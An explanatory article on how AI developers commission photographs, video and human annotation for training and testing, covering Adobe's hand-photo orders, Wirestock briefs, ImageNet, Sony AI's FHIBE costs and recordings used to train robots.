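# Commissioned and human-labelled training data

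## What commissioned and human-labelled training data are

AI models learn from examples, and developers pay people to make some of them. For example, a photographer takes pictures to a developer's order, an office worker outlines the pedestrians in a street scene, and a chemist writes a worked solution or grades one written by a chatbot. The public never sees most of this material, which buyers want only for training or testing models.

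Adobe, the American software company, placed one such order in 2023, when image generators were notorious for malformed hands. In *MISSION*, a brief for photographers, Adobe asked for close-up pictures of hands handling food, in sets of 500 to 1,000, and offered US$60 for each set it accepted. PetaPixel's *Adobe Wants 1,000 Photos of Bananas* (2023) gives the price for hands as $80, and quotes Adobe's promise to use the pictures only for AI training and keep them off its stock-photo site. A photographer could send up to 50 pictures of one person holding one kind of food, as long as each gave different information, such as a new angle, grip or exposure. A magazine editor would have no use for so many similar pictures, but a model can use them to learn what a hand looks like from every side.

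A model needs descriptions to learn what photographs show, but Adobe asked its photographers only for a short description of each set, not of each picture. A developer who wants every picture described has to pay someone else to write the descriptions or have another model write them. *Why Does AI Struggle With Hands?* (Poghosyan, 2026), an article on the blog of Wirestock, a company that sells custom image sets to AI developers, contrasts a typical web caption, "man drinking tea", with the kind a model needs, "left hand in a lateral grasp with three fingers occluded". Poghosyan argues that without such detailed captions, a model takes a partly hidden hand for a complete one and ends up drawing hands with six or seven fingers, fingers that bend at impossible angles, and hands that melt into the things they hold. This explanation is plausible, but Wirestock sells the kind of data the article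 recommends, and Poghosyan reports no experiment.

The photographs in this example are commissioned data, which are images, video, text or recordings that people make to a developer's order for training or testing a model. The descriptions are annotation, which is information added to existing material, such as a caption, an outline around an object or a judgement of quality. An annotator is anyone paid to add such information or to write, rank or grade a model's answers, whatever their job title or contract. Developers usually work through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages the people who make or annotate the data and sells what they produce.

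Datasets often involve only one of the two kinds of paid work. For years, the usual arrangement was to pay annotators to label pictures that had been obtained for free rather than commissioned.

### The other sources of training data

Adobe could have got images of hands from other sources. Since August 2025, European Union law has required companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the market to publish a summary of the models' training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sorts the possible sources into categories, four of which are useful to compare with paid data.

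Scraping is the cheapest method. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, copies their text and images. The developer pays the photographer nothing and gets an enormous number of pictures, but can't choose how they show hands, which are mostly small, blurred or half out of frame. Many developers also download existing crawls, such as those from the non-profit Common Crawl. The Commission lists these separately as publicly available datasets, although they also contain scraped pages.

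A licensed archive is an existing collection whose owner sells permission to train on it. Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*, published in April 2024, describes agreements that let Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple use hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files from the stock agency Shutterstock. The buyer can choose among the pictures in the archive but cannot request new ones, such as a second photo of a hand taken from the left.

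Users' own data is what people type into or upload to a company's products. PetaPixel's *All The Photo Companies That Have Struck Licensing Deals With AI Firms* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the "hundreds of billions of publicly shared images" on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta planned to use for its own generators. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company's filing for its model Claude Opus 5, lists chats from users who allow their use and feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who presses thumbs-down supplies much the same kind of judgement as a paid annotator, but receives no pay or instructions on what to look for.

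Synthetic data is training data, including labels, that a model produces instead of a person. The Commission's narrower category covers data that a developer generates to train one model directly on another's outputs, but excludes the use of AI to enrich existing material, such as by describing images. A developer could therefore have a model caption all its photographs without reporting the captions as synthetic data. The broader definition is more useful for comparisons with human work, because an annotator would otherwise be paid to write those captions.

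The Commission lists "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" under other sources, alongside scanned books and material collected offline, rather than in a category of their own. Developers also combine sources. Anthropic reports using public datasets, licensed and other private collections, its own crawling, user data and synthetic data for a single model.

### Where paid data enters training

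A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The parameters start out random, and training data is the collection of examples used to set them. A program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the one it should have given, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with other examples an enormous number of times.

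Developers train large models in two broad stages, of which the first, pre-training, is by far the larger. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of text. Scraped text is convenient for this because the text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Image generators commonly learn by removing random noise that the program has added to pictures, with captions as a guide, so the quality of the captions matters from the beginning.

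It is hard to commission as much data as a large model is trained on. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images in the training data for Claude Opus 5. Adobe let each photographer submit at most five sets, or 5,000 pictures in total. At that limit, a billion pictures would require 200,000 photographers.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which use smaller and more carefully chosen data to shape how the model behaves. After pre-training alone, a language model continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training teaches it to answer. Most paid writing and judging is used in post-training, much of it for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

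| Paid material | What people make | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned photographs and video | New pictures or footage shot to a brief | Pre-training or later refinement of image and video models; testing |
| Labels and captions | Names, outlines or descriptions on existing material | Pre-training of image generators; the main training of systems that only recognise things |
| Demonstrations | A worked answer or recorded action for the model to imitate | Early post-training; for robots, often the main training |
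| Preference comparisons | A judgement of which of two outputs is better | Post-training, often through a reward model, which learns to predict how highly people would rate an output |
| Rubrics | A list of criteria, by an expert, for scoring an answer | Reinforcement learning; testing |
| Reinforcement learning environments | A simulated task or workplace in which software scores what the model does | Reinforcement learning; testing |

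The boundaries are not strict in practice. A developer with a little very good paid material may well mix it into the last part of pre-training, and can use the same rubric to train one model and test the next.

### From ImageNet to expert annotators

The best-documented early case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began building in the late 2000s. They wanted to illustrate WordNet, a database that groups English words into categories by meaning, with thousands of pictures for each category. They collected candidate pictures from search engines, but most did not match their category. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, reported that an average of 26 percent of the candidates for mammals showed the right animal, and that for the walrus only 4 percent did.

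So people had to check every picture. Li estimated that this would take about 19 years without a break, assuming 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each, three people checking each picture and a speed of two pictures a second. Li and Deng (2017) recalled in *Where have we been?* that the team first tried undergraduates ("miserable", according to the slide) and then considered having software do part of the sorting. They objected that a dataset made by machine can only match the best algorithms of its time, while human labels can help a new algorithm surpass them.

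Amazon Mechanical Turk rescued the ImageNet project in the summer of 2008. Amazon had launched the online marketplace in 2005. According to IEEE Spectrum, it grew out of an internal system for sharing out work that was easy for people and hard to automate. Businesses posted small tasks, such as captioning an image or transcribing a recording, and workers around the world did them for a few cents each. Programmers could build the service into their software. ACM Queue likened the exchange to an ordinary call from one program to another, except that people produced the result. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. Li and Deng count 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries.

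The collection went online in 2009, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on it. The error rate in classifying pictures fell from 28 percent in 2010 to 3 percent by 2016, counting a program as wrong when its five best guesses did not include the right label. Most of the credit goes to neural networks, which made their breakthrough in the 2012 contest, and to the graphics chips that made them practical to train. But those networks also needed millions of labelled pictures, and paid strangers had supplied the labels.

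Self-driving cars created a need for more laborious annotation in the second half of the 2010s. A car must locate pedestrians as well as detect them, so annotators outline each person, vehicle and tree in the footage, frame by frame. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) credits such labellers with the cars' ability to recognise pedestrians.

From 2022, much of the paid work moved to language. OpenAI paid people to write demonstrations and compare outputs, used the results to train its models to follow instructions, and released ChatGPT late that year. Checking whether an image shows a walrus has a right answer, but an annotator comparing two replies to a request for advice has to decide what makes a reply good. Training then teaches the model to apply the same standard.

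ChatGPT's success also led developers to seek pictures and recordings. The Shutterstock agreements followed within months. Custom orders had already begun on a small scale. In February 2023, AlgorithmWatch's *A dollar for your face* (2023) described gig workers who sold selfies and photographs of their identity cards for training, and Adobe's order for pictures of hands came later that year. By April 2024, Reuters was reporting on data firms with networks of short-term workers who made visuals and voice samples from scratch. Poghosyan wrote in *Everyday Realism Photography* (February 2026) that developers were relying less on random web images and increasingly commissioning photo sets of everyday life. Poghosyan gives no count of orders, and Wirestock depends on them for income, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

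As chatbots improved, some annotation work began to require more skilled and better-paid people, because a person without training in chemistry, for example, could no longer tell whether an answer about chemistry was right. AFP found that by October 2025 a subsidiary of the data vendor Scale AI was advertising for biologists, Malay speakers and people who could discuss computer code in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. Low-paid work continued as well. AFP also spoke to Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who worked for five labelling platforms at 5 to 25 US cents a task.

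Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the marketplace on 30 September, after what its notice called an assessment. It gave no other reason, and observers explain the closure differently. *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) suggests that machines became able to do the tasks, and cites an estimate by Swiss academics that up to 46 percent of workers were already using AI to do them in 2023. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser quoted in the same article, points to years of low investment by Amazon while competitors entered the market. Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, argues in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that Amazon is abandoning people whose cheap labour it no longer needs. These accounts are compatible, and in all of them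 the demand for human work continues after the platform closes. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for this work.

Outsiders cannot tell from developers' own disclosures how much of a current model depends on that work. The Commission does not require companies to give the proportions of their sources. Anthropic mentions preference data used in reinforcement learning without saying who supplied it, and under "other sources", where paid labelling would go, it names only physical texts. Other evidence is needed to answer the three most important questions about paid data: what the work adds to a model, who bears its costs, and how far it can replace scraping.

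## Commissioning photographs and video

Developers usually order photographs when a model does something badly and their existing pictures can't correct it. Adobe trained its image generator mainly on its own stock library and bought pictures directly from contributors where the library fell short, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried in April 2024. Stock libraries hold what advertisers and magazines buy, so they have many pictures of smiling office workers but few of hands partway through a task, such as peeling a banana.

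Google's phone cameras, which rely on models to find faces and set colour and brightness, had a more serious problem. In *Image equity*, Koenigsberger (2021) described how imaging tools can over-brighten dark skin or wash out its colour, and acknowledged that Google had struggled with this. For the Pixel 6 phone, Google worked with photographers, cinematographers and other image makers known for their pictures of people of colour. AfroTech counted 18 collaborators and 16 photographers. Koenigsberger writes that they helped Google greatly increase the number of portraits of people of colour in the datasets that train its camera models. Google calls the resulting improvements Real Tone.

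This is a documented early case of professional photographers making pictures that trained a model, but the published accounts don't show that Google hired them to do so. Koenigsberger writes that Google "partnered" with them and mentions no pay. On its shop pages, Google says the photographers produce the portraits, which number in the thousands, while testing cameras in difficult light. The effect of the portraits is also hard to judge. The collaborators rated the Pixel 6 best among leading phones at rendering people of colour, but they had helped to make it, and Google had made other changes at the same time, such as adding software to reduce the effect of stray light.

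### Writing the brief

Once a developer knows what is missing, it or its data vendor writes a brief for photographers on what to shoot and how. Poghosyan's February 2026 guide for Wirestock's photographers covers orders for pictures of everyday life. Poghosyan writes that image generators trained on too little everyday variety produce waxy or smeared textures, shadows that don't match the light source, and impossible reflections. The guide gives few reasons for its rules and cites no experiments, but most of the rules make sense given how an image model learns.

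Each set of photographs keeps to one location and one routine or task, such as making breakfast in a particular kitchen. The photographer takes wide, medium and close shots from several angles. Because the kitchen stays the same, most differences between the pictures come from the camera's position, so the set shows how a kettle looks from above, from the side and half hidden behind an arm. The wide shots show how large the kettle is next to the stove, and the close ones show how its steel reflects the window. A model learns little about kitchens in general from one kitchen, so that variety has to come from many photographers working in many homes.

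Wirestock allows basic correction of exposure and colour, but no heavy presets, aggressive noise reduction or over-sharpening. A model trained on edited pictures learns the effects of the editing along with the scene. If software has smoothed the skin in the pictures, for example, the model will learn to draw smooth skin, the waxy look the buyer is paying to get rid of.

The recommended camera settings serve the same purpose. Poghosyan suggests an aperture of f/5.6 to f/8, which keeps both subject and background in focus. Portrait photographers often prefer to blur the background, but blurring a shelf, for example, removes most of the information about it. The guide recommends a fast shutter speed for hands at work to avoid motion blur, even if the picture is grainy as a result. Photographers should also fix the white balance, which compensates for the colour of the light, for each scene.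 Automatic white balance can drift, so the same wall may look yellow in one frame and blue in the next even though nothing in the room has changed.

Photographers have to keep posters, artwork, book covers, television screens and prominent logos out of the frame. This is mainly for legal reasons, because a photographer can't sell rights in somebody else's design, but a generator trained on thousands of shirts with the same logo may also learn to draw it. Under terms in force since 17 April 2026, Adobe can issue an order that explicitly permits photographers to include named third-party designs, for that order only.

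Some commissions require before-and-after pairs. In *Freelance Photographer*, an advertisement for a project on staged scenes, Wirestock seeks photographers who will set up a scene, photograph it, add, remove or replace objects, photograph it again, and briefly note what they changed. Two such pictures and a note can be used to train a model that edits images: the first picture is the input, "remove the lamp" is the instruction, and the second picture is the right answer. Such pairs must be rare on the web, since people seldom publish two photographs of a room that differ by only one object.

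A second advertisement with the same title, Wirestock's *Freelance Photographer* (2026), shows how precise an order can be. It was posted in January 2026 for a project on how clothes fit. Each set consists of seven photographs of one person in six everyday outfits, with prescribed poses and surroundings, and some of the clothes must fit badly. Fashion catalogues contain almost no ill-fitting clothes, so a model trained on them would have few examples to learn from of, say, a jacket two sizes too small. The photographer also records the person's height, weight and basic measurements so that the developer can relate the person's body to how the clothes hang.

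A brief for video also has to cover movement. In its 2024 order, Adobe asked for more than 100 short clips of people walking, showing joy or anger, and handling things such as smartphones and fitness equipment, along with plain shots of feet, hands and eyes. Adobe was then building a video generator and trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had recently demonstrated its own, Sora. In its current guidance for contributors, Adobe gives a ban on sound and slow motion as an example of the technical rules for video. A model trained on slow-motion clips that weren't labelled as such would get the speed of a falling cup wrong.

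Some of the footage that Wirestock records for developers shows people using software. For example, a company with an AI tool for designing websites could commission pictures of someone editing a page in the design program Figma, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI training data provider Wirestock raises $23M in funding* (2026).

### Recruitment, releases and review

Adobe offers its orders, which it calls Missions, through the accounts of selected photographers who already sell on its stock site. Wirestock advertises openly and tests applicants. The test described on its job listings page, *Freelance Video Production*, covers camera control, consistency and the ability to follow structured visual instructions, but not artistic merit. Wirestock requires at least two years of professional experience for the staged scenes, but only a smartphone and people willing to pose for the clothing project.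 Applicants to both projects first make a trial set, which Wirestock pays for only if it approves the result.

The photographer in the clothing project must find an adult participant, organise six outfits, take the measurements and obtain a model release, which is signed permission from the person photographed or filmed. Adobe requires releases for every recognisable person and for private or commercial property, unless the brief makes an exception. It also advises photographers to check that their models accept all the uses its terms permit. Someone who agreed to appear in a stock photograph may not have expected it to be used to train an image generator.

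Adobe's reviewers may take up to 15 business days to review a submission. They reject work for visible trademarks, blur, poor exposure, distorted colour, staged poses, or any departure from the brief, even a wrong filename or a title that isn't in English. They also reject nearly identical pictures, so Adobe forbids contributors to share models or shoot together.

Every order limits the number of submissions, and rejected work counts toward the limit. If Adobe allows five submissions and rejects two, the contributor can't replace them. Adobe doesn't have to accept anything, so the contributor bears the cost of a failed shoot.

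Adobe pays contributors a price they know in advance for accepted work, as "full and final compensation". Contributors may not withdraw the work later unless the law or a technical problem requires it, and they may not tell third parties what Adobe asked for, which helps explain why so few briefs are public. Photographers whose existing stock pictures Adobe uses for training receive a bonus instead, most recently in September 2026. Adobe sets the amount at its own discretion, based partly on how often customers licensed the photographer's work.

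Contributors deliver the files with whatever information the brief requires: titles for Adobe, body measurements for the clothing project, and notes on each change for the staged scenes. This information is easy to collect during the shoot but hard to reconstruct later. For example, an annotator can tell from the picture that a jacket is tight, but not how much the wearer weighs.

A commissioned photograph may have been taken before the commission. Adobe accepts photographs from a contributor's own archive if they fit the brief and have never appeared on its stock site or in another Mission.

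### From selling archives to taking orders

Most of the companies that now fill these orders began by selling existing pictures. An early exception was vAIsual, which opened an online shop for training data in 2022 with more than 600,000 photographs of people. It had shot them specifically for AI training, with releases that covered biometric use. Buyers could be sure of the rights, but they couldn't choose the poses because the photographs had already been taken.

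Wirestock launched in 2018 to help photographers distribute their pictures through stock agencies. It now sells both ready-made and custom datasets to AI developers. SiliconANGLE dates the announcement of this change to 2026, while daily.dev, summarising a TechCrunch report, dates the change to 2023. A gradual change would explain both dates. Wirestock reported having more than 700,000 creators, including photographers, video makers, designers and musicians, in *We've Raised $23M. Here's What We're Building Next* (May 2026). SiliconANGLE puts the company's catalogue at more than 50 million images and videos and its annualised revenue at over $40 million. Its customers include six of the largest makers of AI models, according to daily.dev.

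Wirestock had paid creators $15 million in total by May 2026, according to daily.dev. In its press release, Wirestock says it pays them millions of dollars a month and that payments grew twentyfold in a year. Its revenue of $40 million a year is about $3.3 million a month, so payments of even $2 million a month would be well over half of revenue and would reach $15 million in less than eight months. These figures can all be right if Wirestock paid out nearly all of the $15 million recently, which is possible with twentyfold growth. Divided among 700,000 people, $15 million is about $21 each, but most of them have probably never worked on a custom order. Wirestock does not report separate revenue figures for custom orders and archive licences.

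Shutterstock, which had already licensed its archive to several of the largest technology companies, began offering custom production in October 2025. Its announcement (Shutterstock, 2025) describes datasets made to order by a network of more than two million creators in over 150 countries and by ten production hubs of its own. The hubs can film a scene with several cameras at once or in stereo, with two lenses side by side, which gives a model information about depth that a single photograph lacks. Shutterstock also sells before-and-after pairs and production notes, much as Wirestock does. Daniel Mandell, its head of data licensing, said the company added the service because developers now need "custom, high-quality, human-calibrated signals" in addition to a large archive.

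Mandell has a product to sell, and Shutterstock's accounts do not yet show a boom. Shutterstock (2026) reported that revenue from the part of the business that includes data fell by 47 percent from a year earlier to $21.0 million in the first quarter of 2026, and by 16 percent to $56.1 million in the second. Over the half-year, it fell by about 28 percent. These totals combine custom work with archive licences and other services, so custom orders may have grown while the large archive deals shrank. The totals also vary widely from quarter to quarter, as expected for a business that depends on a few big contracts.

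Shutterstock's main rival, Getty Images (2025), told investors that it also has a business making custom content to meet a customer's particular needs. The two companies had planned a $3.7 billion merger, but Getty called it off after a regulatory obstacle in the United Kingdom (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*). Developers can therefore still use an offer from one company to negotiate with the other.

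### What photographers receive

Adobe's early offers are the best known. Bloomberg reported rates of 6 to 16 cents a photograph, which matches Adobe's 2023 prices of $60 for a set of 1,000 pictures and $80 for a set of 500. In 2024 Adobe offered $120 for a set of videos, which Bloomberg calculated as about $2.62 a minute on average and $7.25 at most. At the average rate, $120 bought about 46 minutes of footage. For a set of 100 clips, that is about 27 seconds and $1.20 a clip, which also had to cover the time spent finding people and asking them to show emotions such as anger. ZDNET's *Adobe is buying videos to train its new AI tool* noted that contributors would probably get neither credit nor royalties, but described the price as in line with the going rate.

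Existing footage soon sold for about as much as Adobe had paid for commissioned footage. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google, the video company Moonvalley and others were paying hundreds of online creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished material, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTubers Are Selling Their Unused Video Footage to AI Companies* (2025). The Star's *YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies* (2025) puts most of it at $1 to $2 a minute, with higher prices for high-resolution and drone footage. These creators had already paid for the filming, so almost everything they received was extra income, while contributors to Adobe's order still had to film their material.

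Buyers pay more per picture for demanding orders. In 2026 Wirestock offered $35 for an approved set of the clothing photographs, or $5 a picture. That is at least 30 times Adobe's old rate, but the photographer has to recruit a participant and may have to pay that person out of the $35. Photographing six changes of clothes and filling in a detailed measurement form also takes much longer than photographing a hand and a banana. VentureBeat had earlier reported a similar range within Wirestock's business, from a few cents a work in bulk archive deals to $15 or $20 for specific needs.

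The buyer pays more than the contributors receive, because the vendor keeps a share. Defined.ai, which licenses data to Google, Meta, Apple and others, told Reuters in 2024 that companies would generally pay $1 to $2 an image and $2 to $4 for a short video. Nobody publishes both what the buyer paid and what the contributors received for the same order, so the vendor's share is unknown.

### Sony AI's photographs of consenting people

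The fullest public account of such a collection comes from Sony AI, the research arm of the Japanese electronics and entertainment group. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe how they gathered the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries or areas, and what it cost.

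FHIBE is a test set, not a training set. Developers use it to check whether a model that recognises faces or describes people works less well for some groups than for others. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that researchers who wanted to test a model for bias had to rely on pictures that other people had collected without proper consent, which made the tests themselves ethically questionable. Sony AI's terms forbid using FHIBE to train programs that classify people by race or gender.

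Sony AI wanted pictures of each person in different circumstances, whereas Wirestock wants many pictures of one scene. Participants could send up to ten photographs, preferably from different weeks. Photographs taken less than seven days apart had to differ in clothes, place and time of day, because a program meant to match faces might otherwise do well by matching clothes. At least 70 percent of each vendor's pictures had to show the person's whole body. Sony AI did not allow filters or digital zoom, and it excluded children because it considered the privacy questions too complicated.

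Participants could submit older photographs of themselves, so the pictures date from May 2011 to January 2024, although collection began in 2023. Accepting older pictures widened the range of places, clothes and cameras (785 models), but it also made cheating easier.

Three data vendors recruited the participants. Everyone in a picture had to sign a consent form that explained how others would use the image and accompanying personal details. Because the forms were in English, participants first had to answer at least two of three vocabulary questions correctly. Sony AI told the vendors not to pay people for recruiting friends and to give only technical help with sign-up, since a helper in a hurry can lead people to consent without understanding what they are agreeing to.

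Participants can withdraw at any time, for any reason, and keep their pay. Sony AI then removes the picture and, where possible, replaces it with one of a person of similar age and ancestry who uses the same pronouns. Adobe's contributors have no such right. The difference is partly one of principle, but withdrawal is also much easier to honour with a test set, because the next test can run without the picture, whereas training has already adjusted a model's parameters to it.

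To check pay, Sony AI asked the vendors for their minimum rates for each task in each region and compared these with local minimum wages from the International Labour Organization. Where the organization had no figure, Sony AI used the minimum wage of a country with similar income per head. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the minimum wage. This may well have been generous, but the figure depends on the vendors' reports and on estimates of how long the task takes. Uploading six old photographs takes little time, so even a modest fee works out to a high hourly rate.

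The participants themselves provided details such as their pronouns, ancestry and hair type. Sony AI had annotators label only what anyone can see in the picture, such as the outline of each body part. Earlier datasets had often relied on annotators to guess a person's race or gender from a photograph.

About one picture in ten contained a bystander, a number plate or some other personal information. Sony AI used an image generator to paint over these areas with plausible background, and people then checked the results. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), Xiang explains that the team considered blurring but wanted stronger privacy without losing the context of the picture. Someone whose face is blurred may still be recognisable by a tattoo, for example. The team ran four kinds of recognition program on the pictures before and after the repairs and found no significant difference in performance.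 To find logos, it used two automatic detectors, reviewed the results and left out the pictures that contained them. The reviewers will have missed some logos, since no reviewer knows every brand.

### What Sony AI rejected

The vendors delivered 28,703 photographs, and Sony AI kept little more than a third. It excluded 6,868 for poor quality or departures from the brief. It also excluded 5,855, about a fifth of those delivered, because of problems with their consent or copyright forms, even though the vendors had already checked those forms.

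It then removed another 3,848 pictures because the person who sent them might not have been the person in them. An automatic web search caught only 321 of these. Reviewers caught the rest, largely by looking for contradictions, such as a landmark that did not fit the stated location. They then searched by hand for a random sample of 400 of the remaining participants and found 14 online, or 3.5 percent. If the sample was typical, searching for the other participants would have turned up several dozen more. A match does not prove fraud, since participants may have posted their own holiday pictures.

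Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own well-intentioned pay policy encouraged the cheating. Tying pay to local minimum wages gives people a reason to claim that they live somewhere richer. The vendors also offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and the suspicious pictures tended to show older people and people with lighter skin. Photographs for Wirestock's clothing order would be much harder to fake in this way, because someone is unlikely to find seven pictures online of the same stranger in six outfits and the prescribed poses.

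FHIBE is still less varied than pictures from the web. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of truly different images in a set. FHIBE scored about 70. Three collections made without the subjects' consent scored 86 to 151, and the better of two earlier collections made with consent scored 42. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera. Models therefore did better on FHIBE than on scraped test pictures in many tasks, which suggests it is an easier test.

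It still revealed faults, and the detailed descriptions helped to explain them. Programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", which Xiang and colleagues traced to their more varied hairstyles. Programs that divide a face into its parts did worse with older people, largely because of grey and white beards. A developer who knows this can order pictures of grey beards, which is much more useful than ordering more pictures of older people in general.

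### What the photographs cost

Sony AI paid the vendors nearly $308,500, or $10.75 for each picture delivered and about $30 for each picture it kept. Fixed costs of around $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and the data platform bring the total to about $758,500, or $74 for each picture kept. This total excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked at least part-time on the project over two to three years.

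| Order | Price per unit | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe photographs, 2023 | 6 to 16 cents an image | Payment to the photographer for accepted sets |
| Adobe video clips, 2024 | About $2.62 a minute on average | Payment to the contributor for an accepted submission |
| Creators' unused footage, 2025 | $1 to $4 a minute | Payment for footage that already existed |
| Wirestock clothing photographs, 2026 | $5 an image | Payment to the photographer, who also finds the participant |
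| FHIBE, per image delivered | $10.75 | Vendors' fees, including for pictures that Sony AI later rejected |
| FHIBE, per image kept | About $74 | Vendors' fees, quality checks, legal services and data platform, but not project staff |

Consent alone does not explain the several-hundredfold gap between Adobe's and Sony AI's figures in the table, because the figures cover different expenses and different kinds of picture. Adobe's 6 to 16 cents is what a photographer received per picture in an accepted set. It leaves out Adobe's reviewers, lawyers and software, as well as the unpaid work in sets that Adobe turned down. The $74 includes the equivalent of nearly all of these. A photographer who already has a model and a bowl of fruit can take the five-hundredth picture in a few seconds, whereas Sony AI had to find, register and check a new person for about every five pictures it kept.

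FHIBE's small size raises the cost per image further. The fixed costs alone come to about $44 an image. A collection ten times as large would have had lower costs per image for legal work and software, but not for having people inspect every image. Leaving people out of the pictures saves more. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 images without human subjects, which cost $1.08 an image, excluding researchers' time.

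Adobe paid photographers 6 cents a picture, while Sony AI paid its vendors $10.75, which also covered the vendors' own costs and profit. A billion photographs would cost $60 million at Adobe's price and nearly $11 billion at Sony AI's. At Sony AI's rejection rate, about 640 million of them would be unusable. Xiang and colleagues hope that others can reuse their methods at much lower cost, but they accept that nobody yet knows how to collect pictures this way at the scale training requires.

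## Filming physical tasks for robots

A model that controls a robot takes in camera pictures and an instruction, such as "put the plates in the rack", and outputs commands for the motors. To learn this by imitation, it needs examples that pair pictures with movements. A photograph of a hand on a kettle doesn't show how to move the hand there, how hard to grip or when to let go. "There's no internet for robotics," says Agarwal, a founder of the data company Human Archive, in Shaastra's *bot see bot do*.

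Deng and Zhou (2026), in *HumanNet*, gathered a million hours of video of people handling objects and using tools, largely by crawling the web. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, put the first-person part, filmed from the position of the person doing the work, at over 800,000 hours. But online videos don't come with measurements of force, such as how hard a cook presses a knife, and a human arm has no motor commands to record. Robots produce such records, but Ma and colleagues estimate that all the public ones total only about 20,000 hours.

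Developers therefore pay for new recordings. Usually, people wear cameras while they do chores or factory work, or operators steer a robot by remote control.

### Head-mounted cameras

The best-known early collection is Ego4D, a two-year project by Facebook and 13 universities. In *Ego4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) report that 931 people in nine countries wore cameras for one to ten hours at a time and filmed 3,670 hours of daily life. Annotators wrote a sentence for each thing the wearer did, or about 13 per minute of video. All the labelling together took more than 250,000 hours, or about 68 hours for each hour of video.

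A sentence like "she picks up the cup" is not enough to control a robot. *EgoStudy* (2026) distinguishes two things a model can learn from video of physical tasks: how the hands move and how their movement changes the scene.

Filmed hand movements first have to be converted into movements a robot could carry out. In *EgoScale*, a project led by Nvidia, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used software to track the camera's movement, so that a turn of the head would not look like a movement of the hand. The software also estimated the positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame. The wrist's path, measured from where the movement began, served as the example for the robot's arm. Another program found the finger joint angles that brought a particular robot hand closest to the human pose without bending any joint too far. The model then learned to predict the next short stretch of movement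 from the picture and the instruction.

Estimates of finger movements are noisy but still useful for training. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

A model can learn how movements change a scene by predicting how a video continues, for example that a cup rises with the hand holding it. This needs no labels, as with predicting the next word of a text.

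### Remote control

An operator can move a robot's arms with hand controls or by wearing sensors. Zheng and colleagues used wrist trackers and gloves that record the pose of the whole hand. Software logs the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the commands sent to it. Annotation can be as little as a sentence naming the task, since the log already contains the right commands. The model learns to predict the operator's next commands from the images and joint positions, so nobody has to convert human hand movements into robot movements.

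This precision takes money and time. Ma and colleagues put even ALOHA, a low-cost set-up, at about $20,000 a station, and it needs a trained operator the whole time. Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) report in *HubEgo-100K* that 50 people took 12 months to produce the 350 hours in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, an average of seven hours each. Robots also move slowly and often stand idle. In the data that Ma and colleagues used, 100 hours of remote control contained about 8,000 recorded movement sequences, while 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000.

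Objectways, a data vendor in the southern Indian town of Karur, uses a cheaper compromise in which workers hold robotic grippers themselves, so the recordings show a robot's grip but not its arms or motors. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026) describes a worker in a test kitchen using robotic pincers fitted with cameras to pick up plates and pour water. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes another worker screwing lids on and off dozens of bottles, a process the company repeats about 100 times.

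According to the Arizona Daily Star, Objectways also annotates videos of robots attempting tasks, including 15,000 in which humanoid robots sorted and folded laundry and sometimes threw it.

### Who films, where and for how much

By 2026, filming chores had become gig work. PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026) reports that hundreds of people in Los Angeles were wearing cameras at home. One of them, Salvador Arciga, earned $80 for two hours of footage. In March, the delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays couriers to film themselves loading a dishwasher or folding clothes, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026). By June, the data vendor Toloka was recruiting Americans for similar work through the job listing *AI Training Specialist (Egocentric Video)* (2026).

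In Chennai, a woman who filmed herself slicing mangoes received 250 rupees an hour, just over $2, according to Dawn (2026). Developers still pay the much higher American rates because kitchens differ between countries. An Objectways employee told NPR that many Indians eat from steel plates, and that a robot using the same grip on a ceramic plate could smash it.

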